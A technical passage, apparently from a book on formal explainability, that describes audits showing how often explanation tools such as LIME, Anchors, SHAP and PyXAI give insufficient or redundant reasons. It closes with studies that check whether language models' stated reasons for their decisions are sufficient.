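An auditor usually wants to know which features the classifier relies on. Constraints can mislead the auditor, because they allow "man" to explain a decision even when the classifier ignores sex. An auditor who suspects discrimination should also look at unconstrained explanations. If one of these is challenged with a counterexample, however, the bank can reply that no such applicant exists, and the two sides then have to argue about the constraint. With a probabilistic explanation, they have to argue about the distribution, and the auditor also needs to check who the exceptions are.

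An impossible counterexample can still be useful to a developer, because data-entry errors and attackers can produce records that match no real person. If the developer makes the system reject such records before they reach the classifier, the constraint holds for every input the classifier receives, and so does any explanation that depends on it. A developer can also test a learned rule by asking whether the system should reject every record that breaks it. Rejecting a record with two months in it is reasonable, but rejecting every applicant who breaks a pattern in last year's data would turn away real customers.

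## What checks of explanation tools have found

A solver can check a claimed explanation with a single query, so researchers can check thousands of them and measure how often a tool's explanations hold over the whole feature space. Ignatiev and colleagues did the first such audit in 2019, on LIME and Anchors.

### The 2019 audit

The audit used five public datasets. For each one, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 80% of the rows, with 50 trees per class, each three tests deep. They then ran LIME and Anchors on every distinct row, 15,467 in total, and sorted the explanations into three groups:

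- *optimistic*, if the solver found a counterexample;
- *pessimistic*, if the explanation was sufficient but contained a redundant feature;
- *realistic*, if it was an AXp.

The table calls these groups refuted, redundant and exact.

| Dataset | Rows | Anchors: refuted | Redundant | Exact | LIME: refuted | Redundant | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
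| Lending (loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Over all the rows together, the solver refuted 64% of Anchors' explanations and 61% of LIME's.

The results for Lending and Recidivism differ so much partly because their correct explanations differ in length. For Lending, Anchors' explanations were almost as long as the correct ones. For Recidivism, the shortest correct explanation of any prediction had four features, but Anchors' explanations averaged 3.3, and rules with only two or three features could not be correct. Anchors adds conditions only until the estimated precision is high enough, which favours short rules.

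On the German credit dataset, only three of Anchors' 1,000 explanations passed the check. At least one of these listed all 21 features, and an explanation that repeats the whole instance cannot have a counterexample.

### Was the audit fair?

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the instance and gives each feature a weight. The user chooses how many features to see, and these are not presented as a sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the size of an AXp that their own solver had found for the same prediction, and treated the features LIME returned as the explanation.

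LIME had one advantage, which was that its explanations always had room for a sufficient set. But knowing the size was little help in choosing the features. For German credit the average size was about nine, and there are 293,930 ways to choose nine features out of 21. Anchors had to find the right length itself, and its explanations for German credit were much too short. That may be why LIME did better on this dataset, so the table isn't a like-for-like comparison of the two tools.

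A more basic objection is that LIME's weights measure how strongly each feature influences the prediction near the instance, so the features with the largest weights need not together guarantee the class. The LIME columns therefore test a common reading of LIME's output, that the top few features are "the reason" for the prediction. For four of the five models, this reading is usually wrong.

The claims made for Anchors come closer to sufficiency. Its formal definition allows exceptions, so a refuted rule may still meet the 95% threshold. But its creators also describe anchors informally as rules that settle the prediction, so that changing the instance's other values has no effect. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, takes this description literally and concludes that Anchors doesn't fit it. The audit supports that conclusion but doesn't test the formal definition.

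Marques-Silva concedes that the audit treats every combination of values as possible. In a later audit, described in the previous section, Yu and colleagues found that rules learned from the data removed many of the failures, but far from all.

### How often a refuted rule fails

A rule with one freak counterexample and a rule that fails half the time both count as refuted. To tell them apart, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used a *model counter*. A SAT solver looks for one solution to a formula, whereas a model counter works out how many there are. ("Model" here is the logicians' word for a solution.) Two counts give the precision of a rule over the whole feature space:

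> precision = matching inputs with the instance's class ÷ all matching inputs

The pit viper rule from Anchors has a precision of 3/32, or about 9%, by this measure, because three of the 32 combinations of the free tested features gave "reptile".

This 2019 study used small binarized neural networks with about 25 neurons per layer. Even these became formulas with up to 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. Anchors explained 300 randomly selected inputs from each of three datasets and reported an average precision of over 0.99 on each. The table shows how far, on average, the counted precision fell below the reported precision.

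| Dataset | Gap over all matching inputs | Gap over matching inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

An input counts as near if it differs from the instance in at most half of the features the rule leaves free. On the Adult data, a typical rule that Anchors rated at 0.99 held for only about 65% of all matching inputs, so counterexamples were not rare, at least for these networks.

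Exact counting was too slow, so the researchers used an approximate counter. With their settings, it guarantees only an 80% or better chance that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value. In practice its error is usually about 4%, which is too small to explain the gaps.

The choice of distribution better explains the difference in precision. The model counter gives every combination of values the same weight, whereas Anchors fills in the free features from real rows of data. The same rule can therefore have a precision of 0.99 by one measure and 0.65 by the other, even if both calculations are correct. Narodytska and colleagues call some of Anchors' estimates unrealistically high. This description is right if the user wants to know about all possible inputs, but the study doesn't show that Anchors misjudged precision under its own distribution.

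### Reading a reason off a simple model

Some researchers recommend using models that are simple enough to need no explanation tool. A *decision list*, for example, is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the class. The rule that applied seems to be the obvious explanation, but it can fail the same check. Marques-Silva gives a list that begins as follows:

1. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, the class is 1.
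2. Otherwise, if x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, the class is 0.
3. Otherwise, if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the class is 1.
4. Otherwise, if x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, the class is 0.

For the instance 010101, rule 2 applies and assigns class 0. Taking the explanation directly from the rule gives {2,4,6}. But the input 111101 also has these three values, and rule 1 puts it in class 1 before rule 2 can apply.

Adding feature 3 repairs the explanation, because rules 1 and 3 can't apply when x₃ = 0. Feature 2 then becomes redundant, because if x₂ were 0, rule 2 would no longer apply but rule 4 would give the same class. Removing feature 2 gives the AXp {3,4,6}, which includes feature 3 even though rule 2 doesn't mention it, and omits feature 2 even though rule 2 does. Adding feature 1 instead of feature 3 gives a different AXp, {1,2,4,6}.

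Decision trees have the milder problem of redundancy. In the tic-tac-toe tree from the first section, six of the eight paths contain redundant features.

### Shapley values and sufficiency

SHAP, probably the most widely used explanation tool, is based on *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a classifier, the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the classifier's expected output when we fix that feature at the instance's value, averaged over all the orders in which we could fix the features.

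Marques-Silva compares exact Shapley values with AXps for a classifier with four yes-or-no features. The class is 1 if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the first three features are on. Otherwise it is 0. The instance is 1111, with class 0. Its only AXp is {1,2,3}, because the class is 0 whenever the first three features are all on. Feature 4 is in no AXp, yet it has the largest Shapley value:

| Feature | In an AXp? | Shapley value |
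|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | −0.12 each |
| 4 | no | 0.17 |

Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. The example does show that we can't read a sufficient reason off a ranking of scores. But although feature 4 is irrelevant to guaranteeing the class, it does affect the average output. The class can be 1 only if feature 4 is on, so fixing it at 1 raises the average, and the positive sign of its score correctly shows that it counts against the prediction of class 0.

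### A prover with a bug

Logic-based tools are meant to avoid all these failures. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say in *PyXAI* that their library works from the model itself, which is supposed to ensure that its explanations are faithful. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They counted PyXAI's insufficient abductive explanations separately from those that were sufficient but redundant, and made the same distinction for contrastive explanations.

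PyXAI's developers published a reply that accepts part of the criticism. They say that the insufficient explanations were rare and the discrepancies over minimality were numerous, and they give a different reason for each.

The insufficient explanations came from a bug in PyXAI, which applied the tie rule incorrectly when the trees in a two-class random forest split their votes equally. Suppose a forest has four trees and predicts class 0 in a tie. An explanation that guarantees only two votes for class 1 is then insufficient, but a tool that counts a tie as class 1 will accept it. The developers have fixed the bug and expect that such cases would have been rarer in forests with more trees. That seems plausible, although the search for a minimal explanation removes features until the guarantee only just holds, so it may produce ties more often than ordinary predictions do.

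The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to the two sides defining explanations differently. The critics' explanations fix features at the instance's values, such as "age is 25", while PyXAI's use conditions that the trees test, such as "age is over 5". In their reply, the developers illustrate the difference with a model that decides whether a patient can receive a medication.

| Age | Vaccinated? | Medication allowed? |
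|---|---|---|
| 5 or under | either | no |
| over 5, up to 30 | either | yes |
| over 30 | no | yes |
| over 30 | yes | no |

The patient is 25 and unvaccinated, so the model allows the medication. If we fix features at their values, the only abductive explanation (AXp) is the patient's age, but if we use conditions instead, there are two minimal explanations.

| Explanation | Patients it covers | Features it mentions |
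|---|---|---|
| Age is 25 | all 25-year-olds | age |
| Over 5 and not over 30 | everyone in that age range | age |
| Over 5 and not vaccinated | all unvaccinated people over 5 | age and vaccination |

The last explanation needs both of its conditions. Without "not vaccinated", it would cover vaccinated 60-year-olds, for whom the model refuses the medication, and without "over 5", it would cover small children. The critics' test still marks the explanation as redundant, because it mentions vaccination although the age of 25 is enough by itself.

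Conditions can also reveal faults in the model. A doctor would probably accept "age is 25" as a reason. But if the reason were "age is over 5", a doctor who knows that children must not take this medication would see that the model allows it for six-year-olds.

For contrastive explanations, the difference is even greater. With whole features, the only CXp is the patient's age, which doesn't show what change is needed. Being 26, for example, would not change the outcome. Under PyXAI's conditions, the patient would have to be either 5 or under, or over 30 and vaccinated. Only the second change is possible for a 25-year-old, and it involves vaccination, which the critics' definition treats as redundant.

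### What each side of the dispute establishes

An abductive explanation that the critics showed to be insufficient is false under both definitions. Suppose PyXAI returns some conditions on age and vaccination, and the critics find a patient with the same age and vaccination status as the original one but a different prediction. This patient also meets all of PyXAI's conditions, so those conditions don't guarantee the prediction. The critics therefore showed that software built to give guarantees had given some false ones.

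The critics' redundancy figures don't show that PyXAI failed at what it was designed to do, because an explanation can be minimal in its conditions and still mention more features than necessary. The developers are right that testers have to judge a program against its own specification. But both sides use the term "abductive explanation", so a user who reads only the list of features in PyXAI's output could easily assume the critics' definition.

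In *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023), written with Peter Stuckey, three of the four critics themselves acknowledge that naming a single value, as "age is 25" does, gives little insight when a feature is a real number. They propose enlarging the set of allowed values for as long as the explanation remains sufficient. In the medication example, this turns "age is 25" into "over 5 and not over 30", the first of PyXAI's two explanations. The method wouldn't produce the second, because it keeps vaccination free throughout.

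The two sides also disagree about examples of false contrastive explanations. The developers say that PyXAI doesn't return these when it uses its domain theory, the constraints that connect conditions on the same feature. A small example shows why the theory matters. Suppose two trees test the age of a 40-year-old patient, while the outputs of all the other trees add up to 0:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
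|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 and over 30 (the patient) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over 5, not over 30 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Not over 5, not over 30 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Not over 5, but over 30 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

If the class depends on whether the score is above 0, no change of age can alter the class. But without a domain theory, a tool could flip only "over 5", reach the impossible last row and report a contrastive explanation.

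These examples show that PyXAI's guarantee depends on whether the user applies the domain theory, which is a setting. If users should always apply it, the examples don't show an error in the method, but a user who leaves it out can still get a false explanation. It would be safer for such a tool to refuse to run without the theory, or at least to display a warning.

### Certified explainers

One response to such bugs is to *certify* the software by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. In 2026, Marques-Silva noted some work on certifying logic-based explainers, but considered it more important that researchers had shown that publicly available explainers can contain bugs.

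Developers can certify the program once or have it produce evidence for each explanation. A proof that the program is correct covers all its future results, but each new type of model and each important change to the code needs a new proof. Evidence for individual explanations is easier to add to existing tools. For an AXp, the evidence is the counterexamples and the proof described in the section on repairing explanations. Anyone can check the counterexamples by running the model. Many SAT solvers can output the proof step by step, and a much simpler program can then check it.

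Either method could have missed the tie bug, because a correct proof can rest on a faulty encoding. Ruling this out requires a specification that includes exactly how the deployed program calculates its predictions. An independent team that repeats the check with its own encoding has a good chance of finding such a mistake, because it is unlikely to make the same one.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

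People can ask a language model for a decision and the reasons for it in the same answer. In principle, we can check these reasons as before, by holding them fixed, varying the rest of the input and seeing whether the decision changes. But large language models are far too big for the solvers and verifiers described earlier, so researchers can only try individual inputs, which may show that the stated reasons are insufficient but can't prove them sufficient.

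In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran a limited version of this test on two tasks. In the first, the model matched a client, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 synthetic inputs, and the model had to name, in order, the three factors that had influenced it most.

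To measure how sufficient a factor was, the researchers kept it and removed the others, either by replacing the client's other 17 features with "unknown" or by deleting the other risky passages from the prompt. They ran each altered input three times and recorded how often the model repeated its original decision. The table gives averages over eight model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Four of the settings were the same GPT model with different amounts of reasoning.

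| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and measured sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Answers that omitted a more sufficient factor than one they named | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons were therefore informative but unreliable. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that names three reasons leaves out at most one risky passage in a prompt that has three or four, but 15 items in a client profile. The models also named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice did more to preserve the rating.

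Omissions were less common at higher reasoning settings. For GPT-5.4, the share of advisor answers that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. For prompts, the share fell from 25% to 3%. The model's ranking of its three factors did not improve as steadily.

This test is much weaker than a search for counterexamples. It replaces the missing information with only one alternative, "unknown", which may affect a model differently from any real value. It also tests each of the three factors separately. In the sixteen-input classifier from the first section, {1,2} guarantees the class of 1111, but neither feature does so alone. A model that gave those two features as its reasons could score poorly even though it was right.

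An exact test is possible when a language model explains a decision made by a small set of rules. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes such a task for small language models. The model is not shown the rules, but it can check whether a set of features is sufficient before answering. A program with a list of all the AXps then scores whether the answer is sufficient and, separately, whether it is an exact AXp.

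Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, used an exact test to check whether 20 language models gave sufficient reasons when explaining refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing and student aid. A program went through every possible case to find all the AXps of each refusal. Another language model extracted the features that each explanation cited. The stated reason is sufficient if these features include a complete AXp.

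In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high, which is a correct AXp. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of its home. By the duality between AXps and CXps, a change that reverses the decision must involve a feature from every AXp, and the explanation gave only one of the two AXps.

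In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that cited a complete abductive explanation (AXp), changing the cited features could not have reversed the refusal. The most capable models did much better, citing enough features to reverse at least 92% of the refusals that had several independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal, instead of just an explanation, helped all the openly available models that had room to improve.
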